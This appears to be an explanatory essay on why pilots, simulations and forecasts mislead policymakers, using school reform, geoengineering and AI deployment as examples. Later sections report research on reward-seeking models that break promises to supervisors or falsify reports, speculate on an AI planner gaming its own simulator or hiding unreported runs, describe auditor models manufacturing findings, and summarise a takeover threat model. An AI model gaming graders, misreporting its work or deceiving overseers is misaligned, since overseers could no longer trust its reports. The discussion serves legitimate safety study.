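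But Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which leaves "an unavoidable constant delay". The essay's closest parallel to the city's problem is a drug against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes that better models of human biology will help, along with an early measurement in the form of a biological marker of ageing that can't be gamed.

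In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what societies will permit. They argue that new knowledge about medicines or economic policy will probably require experiments on people, and that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale these up rapidly. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by collecting data as they drive, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much further each version could go than the last. They add that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so each may have to learn for itself.

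Both sides accept that the outside world sets limits, and they differ mainly over how long those limits will last. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of them, for example by improving the system of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of the limits protect people and should stay. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but sees human imperfections and institutions as tighter constraints than he does. By contrast, a response on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident the bottlenecks are unavoidable.

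The disagreement matters less to the city than how many rounds of trials it has to run. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. The city could try four timetables at once in four groups of schools and compare reading scores after two years. But if each timetable had to build on the results of the one before, four rounds would take eight years, or 76 years if the council waited each time for pupils to turn 25. Trammell notes that an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test more ideas in parallel, but nobody has an accurate simulator of how a child grows up.

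### Nudges that looked six times as strong

A quick trial is useful to the council only if its result still holds when the city applies the measure to everyone. Results from small studies often don't hold at that scale, sometimes because the study overestimated the benefit.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared academic and government trials of nudges, small changes in how officials or companies present a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. In the academic papers, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two government teams in the United States, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

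The academic trials were much smaller than the government ones: the typical group that received a nudge had 484 people, compared with 10,006 (DellaVigna and Linos 2020, an earlier version of the paper). A typical academic trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. This implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so a result had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, any trial of that size that finds a significant benefit must overstate the effect at least threefold.

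That would do little harm if researchers published everything, because low results would balance the high ones. But DellaVigna and Linos estimated in 2020 that trials with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of being published. In the 2022 version of their paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while governments tended to send letters and emails.

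Most of the apparent loss therefore did not come from scale. The government teams avoided the bias by recording every trial, regardless of result, and a council that reads about successful school pilots should look for a similar record. An AI that designs a reform from published studies may start from the same inflated figures. People who know the published work seem to make this mistake too. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the effect of the government nudges, the median prediction was 4 points, while people who ran nudges professionally predicted 1.95.

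### The same teachers' contract under two employers

The early results from hiring extra teachers on short-term contracts held up in Kenya, but only when a charity ran the programme. Trials in India and western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when a charity hired these teachers. The teachers cost much less than civil servants and had a reason to work hard, because schools could choose not to renew their contracts. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national version.

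In *Scaling Up What Works* (2013), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the use of contract teachers in 192 schools across Kenya. They randomly assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, 64 to get one through the government, and 64 to get none. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the World Vision group, but the researchers found no effect in the government group.

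Location doesn't explain the difference, because the charity's programme worked in varied conditions across Kenya. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, found that differences between the teachers explained little of it either. The research network J-PAL describes some of the differences in delivery in *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*:

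| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Contract teachers present in class | 72.7% | 62.8% |
| Delay in paying salaries | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96.1% | 85% |

Politics probably mattered too. The teachers' union had little to fear from a few contract teachers in a pilot, but it fought a plan to hire 18,000 of them and demanded permanent jobs for all. Teachers on government contracts were then less likely to believe that their jobs depended on their performance. Bold and colleagues call their evidence on causes suggestive. Late pay was associated with smaller gains in test scores, but they found no such link for missed monitoring visits.

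The obvious precaution is to have the people who will run the full measure also run the pilot, with their usual budget and payroll. Even such a pilot would not have provoked the union unless the union expected a national programme to follow. Bold and colleagues could observe the union's reaction because the national programme was already under way. The government had hired the 18,000 teachers in October 2010, under political pressure from outside the education ministry. That was four months after the trial began and a year before it ended, so the trial's evidence, though good, came too late for that decision.

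### Jobs that would have gone to somebody else

Even a large, well-run and fully published trial can mislead if the people who get help gain at the expense of those who don't. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, looked for this effect in a French programme that offered intensive job counselling to young graduates. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers who would get the offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly selected the job seekers within each market.

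According to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, graduates who were offered job-placement counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term work after eight months than job seekers in the same area who weren't. But those who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have found such work than job seekers in areas where nobody was. Compared with people in those areas, graduates who got the offer were only about 0.4 points more likely to have found long-term work. An ordinary trial would have measured only the 2.5-point difference and been reported as a success. Even that difference had disappeared after twelve months.

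The same thing could happen to the school reform. Suppose local employers take on 100 trainees a year, and ten of them used to come from the tenth of schools that convert first. If the reform makes pupils from these schools stand out, they may get twenty of the places, and the reform will seem to double a pupil's chances. Once every school has converted, employers will still take on 100 trainees, unless better-prepared applicants lead them to hire more.

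To detect this, researchers have to assign the reform to whole towns and compare them with towns that don't have it, which makes a trial much less precise for its size. Pupils in one town share employers, bus routes and a local economy, so their results tend to move together. If *m* pupils live in each town and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ within it, the trial gives about as much information as one that assigns pupils individually and has

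total pupils ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

of them. With 1,000 pupils in each of twenty towns and a correlation of only 0.02, the 20,000 pupils are worth about 950. The French researchers had 235 labour markets to work with, whereas a single city has one and would need other cities to join.

Small trials can also make a change look worse than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. A trial of one electric motor in an old factory would have shown little benefit. Similarly, a school that tries a later start on its own may struggle because buses and after-school clubs still run on the old schedule.

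### Places that were always likely to do well

China has tried out policies in selected places since the 1980s before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied 633 of these experiments. More than 80% took place in areas that were better off than the rest. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this tendency to officials' incentives, since politicians who could win promotion were keener to take part and patronage influenced which places ministers picked.

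Local governments also tried harder during an experiment, spending almost 5% more than usual on the policy area being tested. The policy then spread to the whole country without this extra spending. The central government didn't fully allow for such advantages. A policy was more likely to go national if its test sites happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the experiment, even though the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked.

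A council can correct for an unrepresentative choice of pilot schools if it has tested some of every kind. Suppose a reform raises reading scores by 8 points in well-off neighbourhoods and 2 points in poor ones, and 30% of the city's schools are in well-off neighbourhoods. A pilot with 80% of its schools in well-off neighbourhoods will find an average gain of 6.8 points, but the citywide gain would be 3.8. The council can calculate the citywide gain by weighting the two results by each group's true share of schools. It can't do this if the pilot included no schools in poor neighbourhoods, so it is safer to draw the pilot schools by lot from the full list.

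Weighting can't remove the effect of extra money or attention. The council could fix the pilot schools' budgets at a level it can afford for every school, but it can't easily stop a head teacher from working weekends because the mayor is following the pilot.

### The same AI tutor in different schools

A measure's effect can depend on its setting even when the trial is unbiased. In Kenya, the government's contract teachers made no difference on average, but J-PAL reports that the government got its best results where central authorities did the hiring, whereas the charity could rely on local oversight.

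An AI tutor's effect might vary just as much. Suppose three cities each run a sound randomised trial of the same tutor. In the first, teachers lead the sessions, and maths scores rise by 0.25 standard deviations. In the second, the tutor is optional, most pupils ignore it, and scores hardly change. In the third, pupils let the tutor do their homework, and scores fall by the same amount as they rose in the first.

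The average effect would be close to zero, which is far from the effect in the first and third cities. If the cities also differed in their pupils' ages, or in what pupils would otherwise have been doing, the three results couldn't show how much the teachers mattered. A school system could test how much teachers matter by giving every pupil the same tutor and randomly choosing which classes use it in teacher-led lessons.

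If the AI's plan for the council's schools included this tutor, someone could cite one of the three trials to support almost any expectation of how well it would work. The trial in the schools most like the council's would be the best guide, but the council would still need a local trial.

### Converting the schools in stages

The council already plans to convert a tenth of the schools each year. If it chooses the order by lottery, the roll-out becomes an experiment at little extra cost. At the end of year 2, the council can compare the fifth of schools already converted, where ordinary teachers deliver the reform on the ordinary budget, with the schools still waiting.

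The comparison weakens as the roll-out continues. A six-year-old who starts in year 1 at one of the first schools to convert spends all twelve school years under the reform. A child who starts that year at one of the last schools to convert spends nine years under the old timetable and three under the new one. When both are 25, the difference between them will reflect nine extra years of the reform instead of twelve. All children who start school in year 10 or later go to reformed schools, so they have no comparison group of their own age.

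A stopping rule sets in advance which result will halt the roll-out. For example, the council could agree to convert no more schools if eight-year-olds read significantly worse in the reformed schools than in the others. Writing this down makes it harder for councillors who championed the reform to explain away bad results.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, however. Suppose the reform makes no difference, and each annual check has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating harm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each check's chance is lowered to 1%, the five-year chance falls to about 5%, but the council will take longer to notice real harm, especially in the first years, when few schools have converted.

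Trials stopped early because the results look good tend to exaggerate the treatment's benefit, much as the published nudge trials did. Researchers are most likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

The council also has to wait for each result before starting the next stage, or it will repeat Kenya's mistake. Waiting for adult outcomes before each of the nine later stages would take 171 years. The rule therefore has to depend on early measurements such as reading scores, and it can't catch harm that those measurements don't detect.

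### Releasing an AI model in stages

AI companies use pilots too. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so that it could watch for misuse along the way. Companies also let selected organisations or a small share of users try a new model before everyone else. They have an advantage over the city because they see many results within days and can often withdraw a model that causes problems.

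A pilot with real users can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A careful trial on one ward would probably have exposed the problem.

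Rare faults are much harder to find in a small pilot. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of including no such case. After a full release, 100 million conversations would produce about a thousand cases.

Early users may also behave differently from later ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, went wrong in long conversations in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that its developers hadn't expected people to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. Some users may also like a fault, as the people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to.

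Other effects appear only after many people have used a model for a long time. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that chatbots seem to encourage. They expect more such surprises and would rather have institutions that can react quickly than ones that rely on prediction.

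In a two-week pilot with 1% of users, nearly everyone around those users carries on as before. If one pupil in a hundred has an AI that writes good essays, teachers will go on setting essays for homework. Once nearly every pupil has one, teachers may stop. The pilot can't show what pupils will learn from whatever replaces essay homework.

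## What goes wrong when plans are chosen for their simulated or forecast results?

An AI could write a thousand timetables in an afternoon, run each through a simulator and recommend to the council the one whose simulated pupils do best at age 25. Every simulator makes errors, and they matter more when the council adopts whichever plan scores highest, because a plan that the simulator overrates is more likely to be chosen.

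### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose the true values of the thousand plans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The simulator adds a random error to each, with the same average and standard deviation, so it is no more likely to overrate a plan than to underrate it. The plan with the highest score will score about 4.6 on average but be worth only about 2.3. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead, the top score will rise to about 7.2, while the chosen plan's true value will fall to about 1.4.

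Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even when every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. This gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks when the options really differ, because estimation errors then have less influence on the choice. For options one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler first put the average gap at 0.22, but they raised it to 0.54 in their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) because their simulation had contained an error.

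Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what was for sale. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids for oil leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969 came to $900 million, while the second-highest bids came to $370 million. In experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. More bidders mean more chances for somebody to make a large mistake, and more plans have the same effect on the council's choice:

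| Plans tried | Winner's score (error of 1) | Winner's worth (error of 1) | Winner's score (error of 2) | Winner's worth (error of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

Error makes up half of the winning plan's score when the error is 1 and four fifths when it is 2, however many plans the AI tries. Trying more plans raises the winning score, which widens the gap between that score and the plan's worth. The winner's worth rises too, so a longer search still helps a council that doesn't take the scores literally.

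That depends on the errors following a bell curve. Suppose the simulator with an error of 1 also has a bug that adds 20 points to one plan in a thousand, regardless of its merits. The winner is then worth about 1.1 on average if the AI tries ten plans and 1.6 if it tries a hundred, but only 1.0 if it tries a thousand. With a thousand plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one benefits from the bug, and such a plan will almost certainly win. Errors like these have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. Something similar happens when developers generate many answers from a language model and keep the one that an automated judge scores highest. As they generate more answers, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but *Decision System Engineering* notes that its quality on a more trustworthy measure peaks and then falls.

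### Shrinking the score and testing again

The council can correct for the curse by moving each score towards the average of all plans:

expected worth = average + (score − average) × *V*ₜ/(*V*ₜ + *V*ₑ).

*V*ₜ is the square of the standard deviation of the true values, and *V*ₑ is the square of the standard deviation of the errors. Engineers weight the sensor reading for their pump in the same way. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the council halves the winning score of 4.6 to get the true average of 2.3. If they have a standard deviation of 2, it divides the winning score of 7.2 by five to get 1.4. If the reform is worth its cost only above 3, the council should reject both winners, even though both scored well above 3.

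Shrinking can also change which plan ranks first if the simulator is less accurate for some plans than for others. For example, a daring plan that scores 4 with an error of 2 has an expected worth of 0.8, while a familiar plan that scores 2 with an error of 1 has an expected worth of 1. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker needs to choose the best option or estimate how good it is.

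The council needs to know *V*ₜ, *V*ₑ and the average, which are all hard to find out. Running the same simulator many times reveals its random errors but not its faulty rules. The AI may be a better designer than the people behind past reforms, so its typical plan might achieve something even if theirs achieved nothing. In simulations reported in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinking gave the best estimates when researchers' assumptions about the true effects were right. When they wrongly assumed that effects averaged zero, the estimates got worse as the true effects got larger. A council that made this mistake could turn down an excellent plan.

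The council could also run the winner through a second simulator. If the second simulator's errors are unrelated to the first's, the winner's luck won't carry over, and its new score will average 2.3, its true worth. The council could instead run all thousand plans through both simulators and choose the one with the highest average score, which raises the winner's true worth to about 2.6. It would then need a third simulator to get an unbiased estimate for that winner, because it used the first two to choose.

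A second simulator helps much less if it shares the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the original winner's second score will average about 4.1. The council may take that as confirmation, although the plan is still worth only 2.3. Choosing by the average of both scores would then be hardly better than using one simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that agreement between models can be completely misleading by constructing a case in which every policy is equally good, yet the chosen one appears to bring a gain and separately fitted models agree closely with one another.

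### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Once the council publishes a forecast for the winning plan, parents and teachers can react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two examples of predictions that affect outcomes. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, making the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone.

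In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes the forecast *p*. A forecast is self-consistent if *p* = *R*(*p*), meaning that it comes true even after people read it and act on it. If *p* and *R*(*p*) both lie between 0 and 100% and *R* has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists, because the graph of *R* must meet the line where the outcome equals the forecast.

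It may meet the line more than once. Suppose the council forecasts what share of families will keep their children in the city's schools, and parents are reluctant to stay if they expect others to leave:

| Published forecast | Families who then stay |
|---|---|
| 40% or lower | 20% |
| 45% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% or higher | 80% |

A forecast of either 20% or 80% will prove exactly right. If the council pays only for accuracy, the forecaster earns as much for a forecast that empties the schools as for one that keeps them full.

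Correcting the forecast every year doesn't solve this. If the council first publishes 45%, 35% of families stay. If it publishes 35% the next year, only 20% stay, and from then on its forecasts are perfect. If it starts at 55%, the same procedure leads to 80%. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who brought this problem into machine learning in 2020, proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to its predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Between 40% and 60% in the example, each extra point in the forecast changes the outcome by three points, which is too strong for that result to apply. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data people collect after using such a model give no reason to doubt it, even when another model would do better.

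Paying a forecaster for accuracy can even reward a forecast that brings about the bad outcome. Suppose the council asks for the probability that the reform will still be in force in year 10. If the published forecast is 5%, good teachers leave and the chance really is 5%, but if it is 70%, they stay and the chance is 70%. When a forecast *p* matches the true chance, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.05 for the 5% forecast and 0.21 for the 70% forecast. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better by publishing the forecast that makes failure nearly certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error, learning about the world as it is and steering it towards something easier to predict, and a Brier score rewards both.

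Checking calibration doesn't reliably expose the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts that influence outcomes can meet a demanding standard of calibration and still have the largest possible average error. For example, forecasts of 50% might turn every outcome into a coin toss.

### Paying forecasters not to steer

One proposed remedy is to make forecasters compete, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists as joint scoring rules. In a simple version, two forecasters answer the same question and each earns the other's Brier score minus their own. If both say 5% and the reform probably fails, each earns nothing, as they would if both had said 70%. Neither therefore gains from making the outcome easier for both to predict. But the rule gives neither a reason to prefer the better outcome,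 and two copies of one AI could make the same mistakes without either losing money.

Another way is to pay only for secret forecasts, which can't affect events. Grunberg and Modigliani called these private predictions. The council could seal one forecast in ten at random, publish the rest and pay only for the sealed ones. Forecasters would have no reason to steer events, because only secret forecasts would earn them money. However, they would be predicting what happens when no forecast is published, so the published ones could still be wrong once parents reacted to them.

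The council could instead ask for the whole table of reactions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as one of the causes of the outcome, so researchers can try to estimate its effect. With the table, the councillors would see that families' expectations could either empty the schools or fill them. They could then look for ways to reassure parents before publishing anything. But estimating the table requires data on how people responded to different forecasts, and a city that reforms its schools once will have very little.

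### One AI that plans, simulates and reports

The optimizer's curse and performative forecasts can mislead a council even when nobody is trying to deceive it. An AI has a conflict of interest if it writes the plan, runs the simulation and reports the result, and its training has rewarded high scores. It could design a plan to exploit a fault it knows about in the simulator, or change the simulator's rules. It could also run a worthless plan fifty times and report only the best run, which would score about 2.2 if the random error has a standard deviation of 1.

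Whether an AI would do any of this depends partly on what it learned to pursue in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to do what its developers intended or what its grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart because a model behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

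They separated the two by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

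| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Version from early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Version from late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it expected the grader to favor. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, and in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

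The evidence comes from one training run without safety training and mostly from short programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often finished models behave like this. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the pseudonymous vigji tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find it. The tendency may depend on the kind of training. Højmark and colleagues also found a much stronger effect in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the coding style favoured by the grader changed, that model's choice of style shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

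### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning tends to make a habit more frequent if it is already fairly common and earns more reward than the alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a habit's starting frequency and its reward advantage together predicted changes in a model's behaviour better than starting frequency alone. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring how strongly training favours some behaviours over others. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

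Suppose developers divide 10,000 practice attempts evenly among different kinds of task. The model gets 1,000 attempts to learn each task's particular skills if there are ten kinds, but only ten attempts if there are a thousand. In both cases, it could practise working out what the grader rewards and supplying it in all 10,000 attempts. An AI that learned to plan in thousands of simulated cities, all scored by similar programs, would have had this kind of training.

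However, the argument depends on more than varied tasks. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same process, reward-seeking prevails as tasks become more diverse if thinking about reward helps on average and the habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is thinking about reward. One reader objected that if reward-seeking relies on those ordinary skills anyway, a model might do better by improving them. Training can also favour working out what the user wants, another general strategy, where the grader rewards it.

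Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Separate simulators, past reforms and audits

The city could have a separate team build a second simulator from different data and keep it away from the AI that writes the plans. A plan that exploits a fault in the AI's own simulator would probably lose much of its advantage in the second one. This protection is weaker if both simulators use the same language model to predict how parents behave, because a plan favored by that model's errors will do well in both. A second simulator also can't reveal a consequence that both teams left out.

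The city could also withhold the results of past reforms and test whether the simulator predicts them. This would expose a simulator that is usually wrong, and one whose rules the AI had changed to produce flattering results everywhere. But even a simulator that passes can be badly wrong about the winning plan. In the example of a thousand plans, checking fifty ordinary reforms would correctly show a typical error of 1, while the winning plan's score would be too high by 2.3. The past results also need to be absent from the AI's training data, and they become less useful each time someone adjusts the simulator to fit them.

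With a complete record of the AI's work, auditors could find the forty-nine runs it didn't report or a rule it changed halfway through. There is far too much of this work for people to read, so AI companies increasingly use AI auditors, which have their own conflict of interest. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded one version of an auditor for how alarming its findings were and another for identifying behaviour they had hidden in a model. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

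Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two audits of the same model and by including models with nothing to hide. False alarms became rare, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited about as well as the larger Opus 4.6. But they also cite tests in which companies' auditing systems largely failed against models that developers had deliberately made hard to audit. And auditors looking for misconduct will find nothing wrong with an AI that tries a thousand plans, honestly reports every score and recommends the highest-scoring one, even though that plan is worth only half its score.

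## Which decisions cannot be tried out first?

However the AI arrived at its plan, the council can convert a tenth of the schools and look at the results before it converts more. Some decisions have no small version of this kind. For others a small version exists but tells people little about the full one. Better design would have fixed many of the misleading pilots in Kenya, France and China, but it can't fully remove any of these six obstacles:

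- The step cannot be undone. An AI company can offer a model to 1,000 people through its website and withdraw it if they misuse it. If the company gives them the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), they can copy the file and the company can never recall it. The trial release is already a full release.
- There is only one instance. The city has many schools, but the Earth has one climate, so nobody can treat one climate and leave another alone for comparison.
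- The effect appears only above some scale. Suppose each person with a disease infects three others when nobody is immune, and a vaccine protects completely. If a share *p* of people get the vaccine, each case infects 3 × (1 − *p*) others, so outbreaks die out only when *p* is above two thirds. A pilot that vaccinates 10% lowers the figure to 2.7, and the disease goes on spreading.
- The effect takes longer than any pilot. A store for nuclear waste may have to stay sealed for 100,000 years, and a twenty-year trial covers 0.02% of that.
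- People or AIs act differently because they know it is a trial. An extra 500 a month comes to 12,000 over a two-year trial of a basic income and 240,000 over forty years. Someone who would leave a job for the second sum may not do so for the first. AI systems may also notice that they are in a test, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the limits of testing a model just before release.
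- The test would be wrong to run. Researchers could learn a great deal about schooling by keeping a random half of the city's six-year-olds at home until the age of twelve, but no council should let them.

A decision that faces only one obstacle to a trial may still be possible to try out. For example, health officials could vaccinate everybody on a remote island and see whether outbreaks stop there. Running a trial is much harder when a decision faces several obstacles at once.

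### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft or balloons would release sulphur gases into the stratosphere, where they would form a haze of tiny particles.

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and others argued that "geoengineering cannot be tested without full-scale implementation", according to the blog post *Does Testing Really Equal Deployment?* (2011). The first of the argument's two parts concerns the particles. Researchers can release a little sulphur from a balloon into clean air and watch what forms over the next few hours. But a lasting haze needs repeated injections into air that already contains particles. According to theory, the new sulphur makes those particles grow, and larger particles cool the planet less, so the scheme needs more sulphur than the small test suggested.

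The second part concerns noise. Temperature and rainfall vary from year to year anyway, and a small injection disappears in that variation. Volcanoes give an idea of the amounts involved:

| Source | Sulphur dioxide (million tonnes) | Effect on climate |
|---|---|---|
| Kasatochi eruption, 2008 | 1.5 | None that anyone could measure |
| Sarychev eruption, 2009 | About 2 | None that anyone could measure |
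| Proposed scheme | 5 every year | In simulations, a cooler planet with less summer rain in Africa and Asia |
| Pinatubo eruption, 1991 | 20 | About 0.5°C of cooling in 1992, a much weaker Asian monsoon and some loss of ozone |

Small tests quickly become too slow to be useful, because halving the cooling quadruples the time needed to detect it. In a simplified calculation, global temperature typically varies by 0.1°C from one year to the next, and a test switches the haze on in half the years and off in the other half, with immediate effect. After *n* years, chance typically shifts the difference between the two sets of years by 2 × 0.1/√*n* degrees. If researchers want the cooling to be twice that size, a test that cools by 0.1°C takes 16 years and one that cools by 0.05°C takes 64.

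MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that researchers could still learn something useful from a smaller test. They dimmed the sun in a climate model, in cycles of between two and 64 years, and measured how well the response stood out from natural variation. With 90% confidence, a ten-year test with about a tenth of the force of a doubling of carbon dioxide could put an upper limit on the climate's response at 1.5°C above the best estimate. If the best estimate were 2.2°C, the model's own figure, the test would rule out only responses above 3.7°C. Estimating the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a peak force more than a quarter of what it takes to offset a doubling. Measuring the effect on regional rainfall, which matters most to farmers, would take a stronger or longer test.

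A short test of geoengineering can also give misleading results about a permanent scheme. Land cools faster than the sea, and the monsoon depends on the temperature difference between them. In the model, Indian rainfall changed about six times as much for each degree of cooling when the dimming followed a two-year cycle as when it followed a 64-year one. A short test or a volcanic eruption could therefore make a permanent scheme look much worse for the monsoon than it would be. Neither would show slow changes in the oceans.

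The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that one could accurately describe their test as small-scale deployment. Their simulation also dimmed the sun directly, so their result doesn't answer the objection about growing particles. A test strong enough to reveal a change in the monsoon would have to change it for people who had not agreed to take part. Robock's group estimated that the proposed scheme might affect the food and water of more than two billion people.

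Outdoor work has stayed far below that scale. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release particles from a balloon and measure them. It would have cost about $10 million and emitted less sulphur than a flight between Europe and the United States, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Is geoengineering research going outdoors*. Harvard ended the project in 2024 before launching the balloon. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA agreed to fund a few small outdoor experiments, none of them large enough to show how the climate would respond.

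Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that after six decades of papers nobody can tell whether the world could ever use sunlight reflection responsibly. Gruener starts from that decision and works backward to 45 pieces of research that would inform it. Governments may act before that research is done. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind.

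### Handing lasting power to an AI

Suppose a council lets an AI set the school budget for a year but keeps the right to overrule it. Even a very successful year shows only how the AI behaves while people can take the power back. A permanent handover removes that ability, so the trial doesn't test what makes the decision dangerous. The AI may also know that it is being tested. If every country handed over its government to AI, no country would be left for comparison, and the staff who once drew up budgets would gradually forget how.

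The best-known argument that some AI decisions allow no second attempt is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky expects that an AI above some level of ability would be able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers can experiment freely below that level, but a fatal mistake above it would leave no one to learn from it. They must therefore use lessons from weaker systems to get the "first critical try" right.

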